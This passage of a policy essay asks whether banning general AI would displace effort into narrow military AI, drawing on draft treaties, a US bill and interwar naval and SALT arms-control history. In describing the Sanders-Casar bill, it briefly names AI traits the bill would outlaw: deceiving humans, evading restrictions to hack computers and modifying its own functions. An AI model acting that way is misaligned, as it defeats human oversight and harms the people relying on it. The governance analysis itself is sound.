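# Would a Ban on General AI Push States into Racing for Narrow Military AI?

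## What would a ban on general AI leave states free to build?

A ban on general AI is a proposed law or treaty that would stop developers from building AI above some level of breadth and ability but leave more specialised systems legal. General AI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not built for. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising targets or steering a drone. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Most supporters of a ban want above all to prevent superintelligence, because they doubt anyone could control it.

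Suppose the United States and China agree to such a ban and stop training new general models. Neither has promised anything about autonomous drones, software that breaks into foreign networks, or systems that follow people through camera footage, and each still plans for a possible war with the other. The engineers, money and data centres that served general AI are now available for other uses, and both defence ministries have uses for them. Displacement is effort that goes into a permitted class of weapon or system, meaning one that an agreement leaves without limits, because the agreement limited another class. Drone work that would not have happened without the ban is displacement, but drone budgets that were already rising and keep rising at the same rate are not. Even with displacement, both countries could be safer than if they had kept racing to build general AI.

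How much effort states could shift to narrow military AI depends first on what a ban permits. A draft treaty, a book-length essay and a bill in the US Congress show the range of what proposed bans would permit.

### Where the proposals draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty written article by article for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. They operationally define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can reliably predict before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the treaty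 sets its working limits in computation instead. Computation is counted in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.

Article IV of the draft sets the main compute thresholds. Each party bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report each one beforehand, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval or oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

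These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years. They assume each chip runs at half its top speed of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second.

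Even under a cap on computation, better training data and algorithms would keep improving models, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If so, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Article VIII therefore also restricts four kinds of research: methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips.

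Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the line by the character of a system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that have all three, and to superintelligence beyond them, with four measures:

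- standard accounting of the computation that AI uses
- hard caps on computation, written into law and built into chips
- strict liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties
- regulation that grows heavier with a system's risk

The caps would apply to inference, the running of a trained model, as well as to training. The thresholds in the treaty draft mostly don't restrict inference.

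The third proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would bind only the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by also including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

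Besides the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty draft's ceiling. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and names another, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

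The precursor list may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and *Reason* concludes from this that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already build. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar was promoting a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

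The length of a ban also affects how much effort could move into weapons programmes, because they take years to absorb people and money. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might have to last decades. Finke reads Aguirre as opposed to ever building AI of a certain level, though Aguirre's 2025 text allows for humanity to choose to build more powerful systems later, once it understands how to do so safely. The ban in the Sanders-Casar bill has no end date, but the pause could be short.

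### What stays legal

None of the three would stop work on narrow AI as such. Under Article VIII of the treaty draft, research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" so long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. None is military, but the test is what the research does for general AI, not who will use the product, so an autopilot for an attack drone would pass as easily as one for a crop sprayer.

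The draft treaty's commentary on definitions suggests going further and excluding "obviously-safe" software, such as spellcheckers and image recognition, from the treaty's definition of AI. Image recognition is safe in the commentary's sense, since it will not turn into a superintelligence, but weapons also use it to tell tanks from lorries.

States could also build large narrow systems under carve-outs, which the treaty's technical body could grant for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out could permit training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. One for civilian self-driving cars would probably be approved, and much of what engineers learned from building the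 cars would also apply to unmanned military vehicles.

Some general AI would also remain in use, because the treaty draft lets owners keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. An army that used one of them to sort intelligence reports could keep using it, and could adapt it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. The two rivals in the opening case would therefore compete using both narrow systems and ageing general ones.

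The paper accepted this because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That judgement is now harder to defend. In November 2026, according to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period that ended in October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. A treaty signed now would also need to limit inference, which by the paper's own account would be more invasive. Such limits could also cover the general models that armed forces run, and so reduce the range of systems that states are allowed to have.

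Aguirre's alternative to general AI is "Tool AI", meaning systems that may be extremely capable but lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can control to a degree that matches the systems' power. This would leave states a great deal to build. Aguirre notes that narrow systems already outperform people at chess, Go and drone racing, and predicts on the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, that Tool AI would remain an enormous industry even under caps on computation. A drone that finds and attacks targets alone has high autonomy and may have superhuman reflexes, but it has little generality, so it would fall outside the combination Aguirre wants to prohibit. It is less clear whether the drone would count as Tool AI, since Aguirre expects tools to stay under meaningful human control.

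The Sanders-Casar bill is in one respect the strictest of the three on weapons, because even a small model can have one of the five precursor traits named above. A program of any size has a listed trait if it gets around restrictions to break into computer networks, and so does a small model that helps to design a chemical weapon. On paper, then, the bill would close part of the cyber route that the other two proposals leave open, provided that it applies to the agencies that carry out cyber operations. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and a drone autopilot trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations seems to show none of the five traits.

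### Whether the rules reach the armed forces

Under Article IV of the treaty draft, each state promises not to conduct or allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a defence ministry would face the same limit as a company. The ministry could not exceed it even for a model that only recognises targets, because Article II treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. The limits on chip research have no exception for weapons. Articles I to XI otherwise neither exempt military AI nor restrict it by name.

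Militaries would find it awkward to train models in the middle band of the thresholds. A developer who wants to train a model with, say, 10^23 FLOP must show the treaty's technical staff all the training code and data, then wait for both inspectors to sign. Because some of the data will be classified, the draft proposes supervised access with logs to prevent leaks. Even so, an American model for recognising Chinese warships would need a Chinese official's written consent, and neither military is likely to accept that arrangement. It would be easier to train many small models below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, so the draft would steer military work towards the narrow systems it doesn't restrict.

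Scher and colleagues deal with the military directly in their provisions on data centres. Article VII provides for different methods of checking compliance, depending on how sensitive a site is for national security. They acknowledge in the commentary that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but someone would still have to confirm that no prohibited work went on there. The checks are meant to find hidden work on superintelligence, so a site that ran only drone-targeting software would comply.

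Aguirre hopes that national security establishments will use their expertise to make AI tools secure and trustworthy, and regards such tools as a source of both defence and national power. On this view, some shift of effort into military Tool AI would be part of the plan. Aguirre also says that the present race is driven partly by the fear that a rival might gain a decisive advantage. A ban on general AI would remove one reason for that fear, but the states would still be rivals.

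Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill applies the ban to any "person or entity" but does not mention the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon or the National Security Agency could build what a company could not. The penalties it lists, up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations, fit private developers better than government departments. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", a phrase that could leave room for attacks the government has authorised.

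| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would leave legal | Provisions on defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of older models above 10^23; research towards stronger or cheaper general AI and better AI chips | Training below 10^22 FLOP freely, and up to 10^24 with approval; application-specific AI; running existing models | Binds states, with adapted checks for sensitive data centres; Articles I to XI are silent on military AI as a category |
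| *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence; computation above hard caps | Tool AI under human control | Welcomes secure AI tools as a source of defence and national power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; any system with a precursor trait; for a time, work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Smaller systems without a precursor trait | Precursor traits include hacking and help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; the sponsors' summary is silent on the armed forces and intelligence agencies |

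## Why would a limit on one weapon move effort to another?

A treaty that limits one kind of weapon usually does not settle the quarrel that made states want it. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, examined thirteen races between 1840 and the early Cold War. The state that starts a race nearly always wants parity with its rival or superiority over it, and in Huntington's account that goal is not tied to particular weapons. If two countries that match each other in bombers agree to scrap them, both will still want parity and will seek it in missiles or submarines.

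A ban on a weapon also leaves in place the people and money behind it. After a ban on bombers, an air force still has engineers, contractors and a share of the budget to defend. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, describes the Soviet Union as a general justification for the American armed services, which were really competing with one another and with the government's budget office. A service in that position has good reason to replace a lost programme before another service takes the money.

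Ministries can redirect money this way without spending more overall. By Huntington's figures, British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while the Royal Navy was replacing wooden ships with ironclads. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when the navy introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. No treaty caused either shift, so a move from one weapon to another after a treaty is, on its own, weak evidence that the treaty caused it.

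A state that wants the most force for its money buys the best weapon it can get, so if a treaty bans that weapon, the state buys the next best. German delegates raised this problem at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when Russia proposed that nobody increase military budgets for five years. They objected that Russia already had all the soldiers it needed and could still build railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra troops would. Huntington concluded that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, but close some areas to competition "and thereby direct that competition into other channels". A well-known Cold War example is the spread of MIRVs, several separately aimed warheads on one missile, after a 1972 US-Soviet agreement limited the number of launchers.

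Huntington also predicted that limits on numbers would push states to build better weapons, and that limits on innovation would push them to build more. He thought a race in quality was less likely to end in war than a race in numbers, and warned that a ban on testing intercontinental missiles could be disastrous if it set off a race in aircraft and bases. A ban on general AI would limit innovation, so by this reasoning it should lead states to build larger fleets of drones rather than smarter ones. But that prediction is shaky, because the proposed bans would let states keep improving narrow AI.

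### Limits meant to move the competition

Sometimes a government wants the competition to move to another weapon. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), links each of three purposes of arms control to a theory of why wars start. People who blame arms makers and military establishments want disarmament, which would weaken those groups as well as cut weapons. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, through agreements that limit such weapons and allow ones that favour the defender. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, through agreements that restrain the aggressor and preserve the military lead of countries they trust.

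A supporter of disarmament would see the displacement of effort to another weapon as a failure, because the military establishment stays as large as before. A supporter of stability would ask whether the new weapon gives either side more reason to strike first than the old one did. For a government seeking advantage, moving the competition may be the goal. Maurer describes agreements that push a land power to compete at sea, or that turn a race in numbers into a race in technology.

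Maurer's main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences to two sites each. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, had proposed a twelve-site system in March 1969. Its first phase passed the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a tie, and Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest. They began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The treaty set equal numbers, but it still allowed some testing and much research, and Laird and Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build.

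Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, reads the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in a similar way. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union could still compete at sea and in the air, where the United States had advantages in geography, organisation and allies. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, made a similar argument about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He told the Senate that the treaty could widen the American lead because the United States was better at underground tests, which remained legal (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

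A rival's reasons for signing are less obvious. *The Purposes of Arms Control* offers several explanations. One side may deceive the other, a weak leader may need a diplomatic success at home, or the two governments may disagree about how the competition will develop. Each side may also gain something different. In 1922 the United States secured the right to ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, while Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific.

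*Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer, 2021) draws on this history to advise American negotiators to refuse limits on weapons in which the United States has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals keep an advantage in weapons it does not want to build. In 2018, Maurer had suggested that Washington consider how to tailor limits on AI to its own advantage. A government that followed this advice and believed it led in general AI would refuse to ban it. One that expected to lose the race for general AI but do well in drones or cyber operations might propose the ban itself.

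Cameron puts more weight on the interests the superpowers shared. In this account, the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s protected their joint dominance, above all by keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany and other states. American governments kept improving their arsenal under the treaties, partly to reassure nervous allies and win over sceptics at home. Arms control could therefore encourage work on permitted weapons even when nobody was trying to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Maurer's evidence is strongest on what American officials hoped to achieve, and much weaker on whether the Soviets shifted their spending as those officials wanted. Maurer acknowledges that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

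### A worked example

A small model shows when displacement should be large and when it should be absent. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use a standard formula for contests to study how American presidents get arms treaties through the Senate. They find that when dovish presidents cut the weapons a treaty covers, they partly offset the cuts with increases elsewhere, which they trade for support. Their formula has only one kind of military effort. The example here extends it to two weapons, using illustrative numbers.

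Each state's gain is:

(1 − m) + g·m/(m + m′)

Here m is the share of resources a state spends on its military, m′ is its rival's share, and g is the value of the prize they compete for, such as influence over a region. The first term is what the state has left for everything else. The second is the state's portion of the prize, which equals its portion of the two sides' combined military effort.

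A state adds effort until the gain from one more unit, g·m′/(m + m′)², equals the 1 unit of resources it uses. For equal rivals, m and m′ are the same, so the condition becomes g/(4m) = 1, and each puts in g/4. If g is 0.4, each puts in 0.10, a tenth of its resources, and takes half the prize. Each would also take half if both put in 0.05, so both could gain from an agreement that actually lowered their total effort.

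Suppose that two weapons serve this one prize and that the first gives both states more strength for the same effort. Each state puts all 0.10 of its effort into the first weapon. If a treaty bans that weapon, each puts 0.10 into the second, so total effort doesn't fall. This holds even if the second weapon works only half as well, because it works half as well for the rival too and the formula depends only on relative strength.

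The result changes if the states use each weapon to compete for a separate prize, worth 0.24 for the first weapon and 0.16 for the second. Each state then spends 0.06 on the first weapon and 0.04 on the second. Banning the first gives neither state a reason to spend more on the second, so each state's total spending falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

If there is again a single prize, but one side is three times as effective as the other with the permitted weapon, each side spends 0.075 after the ban, because an extra unit of effort changes the outcome less when one side is well ahead. The stronger side takes three-quarters of the prize, and its overall gain rises from 1.10 to 1.225. The weaker side's gain falls from 1.10 to 1.025, so it should refuse the ban unless it gets something in return or misjudges its prospects, much as Maurer's explanations suggest. If the threefold advantage were in the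 banned weapon instead, the ban would make the contest even and raise each side's spending from 0.075 to 0.10, and the leader would refuse it.

| Case | Each state's spending before the ban | Each state's spending after the ban | Displacement per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize, equal rivals | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Separate prizes, equal rivals | 0.10 | 0.04 | None |
| One prize, one side three times as effective with the permitted weapon | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
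| One prize, one side three times as effective with the banned weapon | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Equal rivals move all of the restricted effort to another weapon only under the assumption that one weapon can stand in for the other. In *Multi-activity contests*, a general study of contests such as lobbying and sport, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010) assume instead that each kind of effort needs the others, as a missile needs a guidance system, so they multiply the kinds together. In their model, restricting one kind raises effort in the rest only if the restriction makes the contest more even. Between equal rivals, effort in the rest stays the same, so total effort falls. Real weapons fall between the two assumptions, since a drone can do some of a bomber's work but not all of it.

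The example also assumes that effort moves instantly, whereas a shipyard or a team of programmers may need years to learn new work. It includes no armed services defending their budgets, so it can't show how bureaucratic habit might keep money in defence even when the weapons serve separate purposes. It assumes that both sides comply, but Arbatskaya and Mialon show that two rivals may both gain from a restriction and still each be tempted to break it. It leaves out allies and private companies, although companies do much of the work on general AI. Finally, it counts only spending, and a cheaper weapon can be more likely to start a war or kill more people if one starts.

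### How to tell whether effort was displaced

Whether a limit on one weapon moves effort to another depends first on whether the two serve the same purpose. General AI attracts effort partly because it might automate office work and science, which attack drones cannot do, and partly because it might bring military superiority, an aim that drones and cyber weapons also serve. Rivalry therefore gives states a reason to move the military part of the effort into narrow systems, but not the commercial part.

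A second test is whether the permitted programme was already under way. Historians can observe only what happened, so they can't compare the same world with and without a ban, as the model does. Separating a limit's effect from existing trends is harder still because, as Huntington noted, states find it easiest to limit weapons that matter less to the balance between them. Britain and Germany failed to agree on the relative size of their navies before the First World War but did so in 1935, because air power had become the decisive element between them. Money that went into aircraft after that agreement would probably have gone there anyway. A limit can still displace effort into an existing programme by speeding it up, so the evidence to look for is a change of pace or plan that dates from the negotiations or the treaty.

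The third test is whether total spending on the two classes fell. If it fell by about as much as the limited weapon used to cost, little effort moved. If it barely fell, either most of the effort moved or the permitted programmes were growing for other reasons, and only their earlier plans can show which. Total spending can also fall when effort does move. In the case where one side is better with the permitted weapon, all of each state's remaining spending has moved to that weapon, yet the total is a quarter lower. Recessions and wars also change military budgets, so the total should be compared with what each state had planned to spend before the limit.

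## What did navies build after battleships were limited in 1922?

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It stopped a race to build capital ships, which were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried guns as heavy as a battleship's but had less armour so that they could go faster. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and navies went on building them. This is the clearest early case for testing whether limits on one kind of weapon push states to build others, because historians can compare what navies planned before 1922 with what they built afterwards.

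### What the treaty limited

Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, judges that the United States, unlike Britain and Japan, could afford a naval race in 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap 15 capital ships that the United States was building or had just launched. Six of them were battlecruisers, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Hughes's plan set the three largest battle fleets at about half the size that the General Board, the US Navy's panel of senior officers, had first proposed.

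The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited navies by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For the three largest navies this was a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five powers could not start any for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate caps: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

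Any other warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could have as many as it liked. The Americans had wanted to limit numbers as well, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers that would defend against them, so Hughes settled for the cap on size.

### Battlecruisers that became carriers

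The treaty obliged navies to scrap their surplus capital ships, but Article IX let each navy convert two of them, finished or unfinished, into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". These could be up to 33,000 tons each, although the usual limit was 27,000. The United States converted two of its six unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. At 33,000 tons each, they took up nearly half of the American carrier allowance. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*.

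The conversions were a very direct form of displacement. The shipyards already had the hulls, and when the treaty ruled out their original use, the navies found another. The treaty capped carriers too, but the cap was far above what navies had, and in 1921 the United States had only one. A ban on general AI would leave data centres in much the same position as those hulls.

Fanning calls the ten-year pause in building a sham, because Britain and the United States made aircraft carriers out of some ships they were supposed to scrap. That seems too harsh, since four of the six American battlecruisers never went to sea in any form. But even a few conversions mattered, because carriers went from being experimental in 1922 to being the most important type of warship by the 1940s.

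### The race in cruisers

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet, escorted merchant ships and raided enemy trade. Around the First World War, a typical cruiser displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American cruisers usually had 6-inch guns. After 1922, navies designed most new cruisers at or near the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and these became known as treaty cruisers, or heavy cruisers.

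By early 1927, Japan had begun 12 cruisers since the 1922 treaty, Britain 11 and the United States two. Japan had also begun about 30 submarines, while Britain had begun four and the United States three. By 1930, Britain had 15 heavy cruisers built or building and Japan had 12, while the United States planned 23.

The change was sharpest in Britain, which laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less between 1918 and July 1930, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1930). Yet its admirals thought small cruisers were better for guarding trade, because they could afford more of them. In 1926 the controller of the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, complained that the new heavy cruisers had too much gun and too little protection. Britain kept building them partly because others did. In February 1929 the *Daily Telegraph*'s naval correspondent believed that Britain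 would not have built its latest two but for the actions of other powers, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

In the United States, the battleship ratio became a target for cruisers too, although it did not cover them. The navy secretary told Congress in 1924 that the country would need 21 cruisers of 10,000 tons each to reach a 5:3 ratio with Japan. William Shearer, a publicist who campaigned for a bigger navy, used the same ratio to argue that the fleet had deteriorated. Congress authorised eight cruisers that year but was slow to pay for them.

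### The attempts to close the gap

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. The American delegates proposed the 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain. The British wanted 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light, which would have required about twice that tonnage.

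Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland in 1916, defended the figure of 70 cruisers by explaining how they would be used. He said a fleet of 15 capital ships needed 25 cruisers, which left 45 to protect trade. About 12 of those would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, so 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or one for roughly every 2,500 miles.

The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large ships that could cross it. They would accept a cap on total tonnage, but not a rule requiring some of their ships to carry 6-inch guns. Britain and Japan worked out a compromise of 12 heavy cruisers each for Britain and the United States and eight for Japan, but the Americans rejected it. American shipbuilders, worried about losing orders, had hired Shearer to lobby at Geneva, though Fanning thinks this made little difference. The talks ended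 in August without a treaty.

Britain then dropped two of the three cruisers it had planned to start that year, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament in November. The reason recorded in Hansard was the "situation disclosed" at Geneva. Congress, by contrast, approved 15 more heavy cruisers in February 1929.

The Depression and a change of leaders made agreement easier at the 1930 London conference. President Herbert Hoover overrode the Navy's General Board and accepted fewer heavy cruisers, which had 8-inch guns, and more light cruisers, which had 6-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan (Naval Gazing, *Interwar Naval Diplomacy*, 2019), and capped each navy's total tonnage of light cruisers. It also limited destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in battleship building through 1936.

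The treaty reduced building plans. Britain gave up three heavy cruisers, and Japan dropped plans for more than its existing 12. The United States could finish only 15 of its 23 before 1936, with an option on three more. But the limits were higher than the existing fleets. The table combines ministers' answers to Parliament, from Hansard for 1927 and 1930, with Naval Gazing's figures for light cruisers. Its last row counts every heavy cruiser at the full 10,000 tons, so it slightly overstates what Britain and Japan were allowed.

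| | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, January 1914 | 112 | 35 | 34 |
| Cruisers, February 1927 | 48 | 32 | 33 |
| Heavy cruisers built, building or planned before the London Treaty | 18 | 23 | 12, with more expected |
| Heavy cruisers allowed by the London Treaty | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Tons of cruisers in service and under 20 years old, April 1930 | 327,111 | 90,500 | 166,815 |
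| Most tons of cruisers the London Treaty allowed | 342,200 | 323,500 | 220,450 |

In an exchange recorded in Hansard in April 1930, Joseph Kenworthy, a British member of Parliament, complained that all three cruiser fleets would grow under the agreed figures. The First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, called this unfair because Kenworthy was ignoring ships under construction and the fleets that navies would have had by 1936 without a treaty. Both had a point, since the treaty held navies below their plans but also set a tonnage they could build up to. For the United States, that was more than three times its existing tonnage.

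The London Treaty also left a gap, because it allowed cruisers with 6-inch guns to displace up to 10,000 tons. Britain started building small ones, hoping others would follow. Time's *The Commons* reports that the United States and Japan kept building large ones, and that Britain soon switched to larger ships too. France and Italy never accepted the cruiser limits.

Compliance was harder to check than for battleships, because the rules now covered several classes of ship of many sizes. By 1933 British and American delegates suspected Japan of cheating, but could not agree on what to do about a violator. Younger Japanese officers wanted a better ratio or full equality. When Britain and the United States refused equality at a second London conference, the Japanese delegation walked out. Japan had already given the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required, and the limits on total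 tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936, about six years after they had been extended to smaller ships.

### Did the treaty cause the cruiser race?

Cruisers were a poor substitute for battleships. A writer in the September 1931 issue of *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, thought that heavy cruisers could not survive long against a battle line and were mainly useful for hunting the smaller cruisers that raided trade. If so, the treaty should have shifted little effort from battleships to cruisers. But a heavy cruiser was the most powerful surface warship a navy could start building without using up a quota, so admirals and shipyards had a reason to want it.

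Much of the building would also have happened without the treaty. In 1920 an American admiral proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons to the General Board, which by 1921 favoured 8-inch guns. American officers had admired Britain's wartime *Hawkins* class, which displaced 9,750 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. Hughes took the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns from the Board's advice, so they matched a ship that the US Navy already wanted.

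Japan's 1920 plan included 12 cruisers, 32 destroyers and 28 submarines. Between the 1922 treaty and early 1927, Japan began building 12 cruisers, 35 destroyers and about 30 submarines. The comparison is rough, because Japan may have started some of the planned ships before 1922, but it suggests that the treaty caused little, if any, surge in building.

Britain needed to replace its ageing wartime cruisers, 34 of which were at least ten years old by 1930. The government described its first five new cruisers, all laid down by March 1925, as replacements (Hansard). Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister who had announced new cruisers in 1923, also hoped the work would relieve unemployment in the dockyards.

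The argument that the treaty caused the race depends more on the kind of ship navies built than on the number. The *Proceedings* writer argued that the war had shown the value of fast light cruisers and of battlecruisers, and that the conference then created a heavy cruiser "no navy could subsequently afford to be without". Destroyers had to become larger and carriers better armed in response, at a cost the treaty's framers had not foreseen. Britain built only heavy cruisers for years while asking other countries to build light ones, which supports this argument. The American record supports it less, because the US Navy's sketches of 1920 ranged from 8,250 to 12,000 tons, so the cap may have kept some American cruisers smaller than they would otherwise have been.

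The treaty probably changed the size and guns of cruisers, especially in Britain, more than it changed the number that navies built. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if developers who would have been content with smaller models trained models right up to the limit because their rivals did.

### How large was the new competition?

The cruiser race was smaller than the race in capital ships would have been if navies had carried out their plans. Hughes offered to scrap 15 American ships, but the final treaty let the United States finish two of them as battleships, and two more became carriers. Even at 35,000 tons each, which most would have exceeded, the other 11 would have totaled 385,000 tons. The 23 planned heavy cruisers would have totaled 230,000 tons, and the 18 that the London Treaty allowed would have totaled 180,000.

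But the navies might never have carried out those plans. Congress repeatedly refused to pay for new ships in the 1920s and might have refused to pay for the capital ships too. Naval Gazing argues that fleets probably wouldn't have been much larger without the treaties, because neither the British nor the American government would have tolerated another arms race. It suggests that the limits even helped the navies during the Depression, by giving them a target they could cite to their governments. Naval budgets did fall after 1921, though partly because the war had ended.

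The smaller race still did political damage. Britain and the United States were unlikely enemies, yet they spent the late 1920s quarrelling over the calibre of cruiser guns. In Japan, the compromise that Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted at the London naval conference led to his assassination. In Fanning's account, his assassination helped bring down the country's last liberal cabinet before 1945.

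## Did SALT move the nuclear race into multiple warheads and cruise missiles?

Fifty years after the Washington conference, the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles much as the naval powers had limited battleships, by capping large objects that each side could count. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Neither limited multiple warheads (MIRVs) or cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. By the end of the decade both countries had deployed MIRVs on a large scale, and the United States was developing three kinds of long-range cruise missile.

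### What SALT I counted

The Interim Agreement counted launchers, meaning intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) silos and submarine launch tubes. It froze both forces near their existing size, with an option to add some submarine missiles. The Soviet ceilings were higher. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, part of an official history of the Pentagon, says this compensated for American leads in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy.

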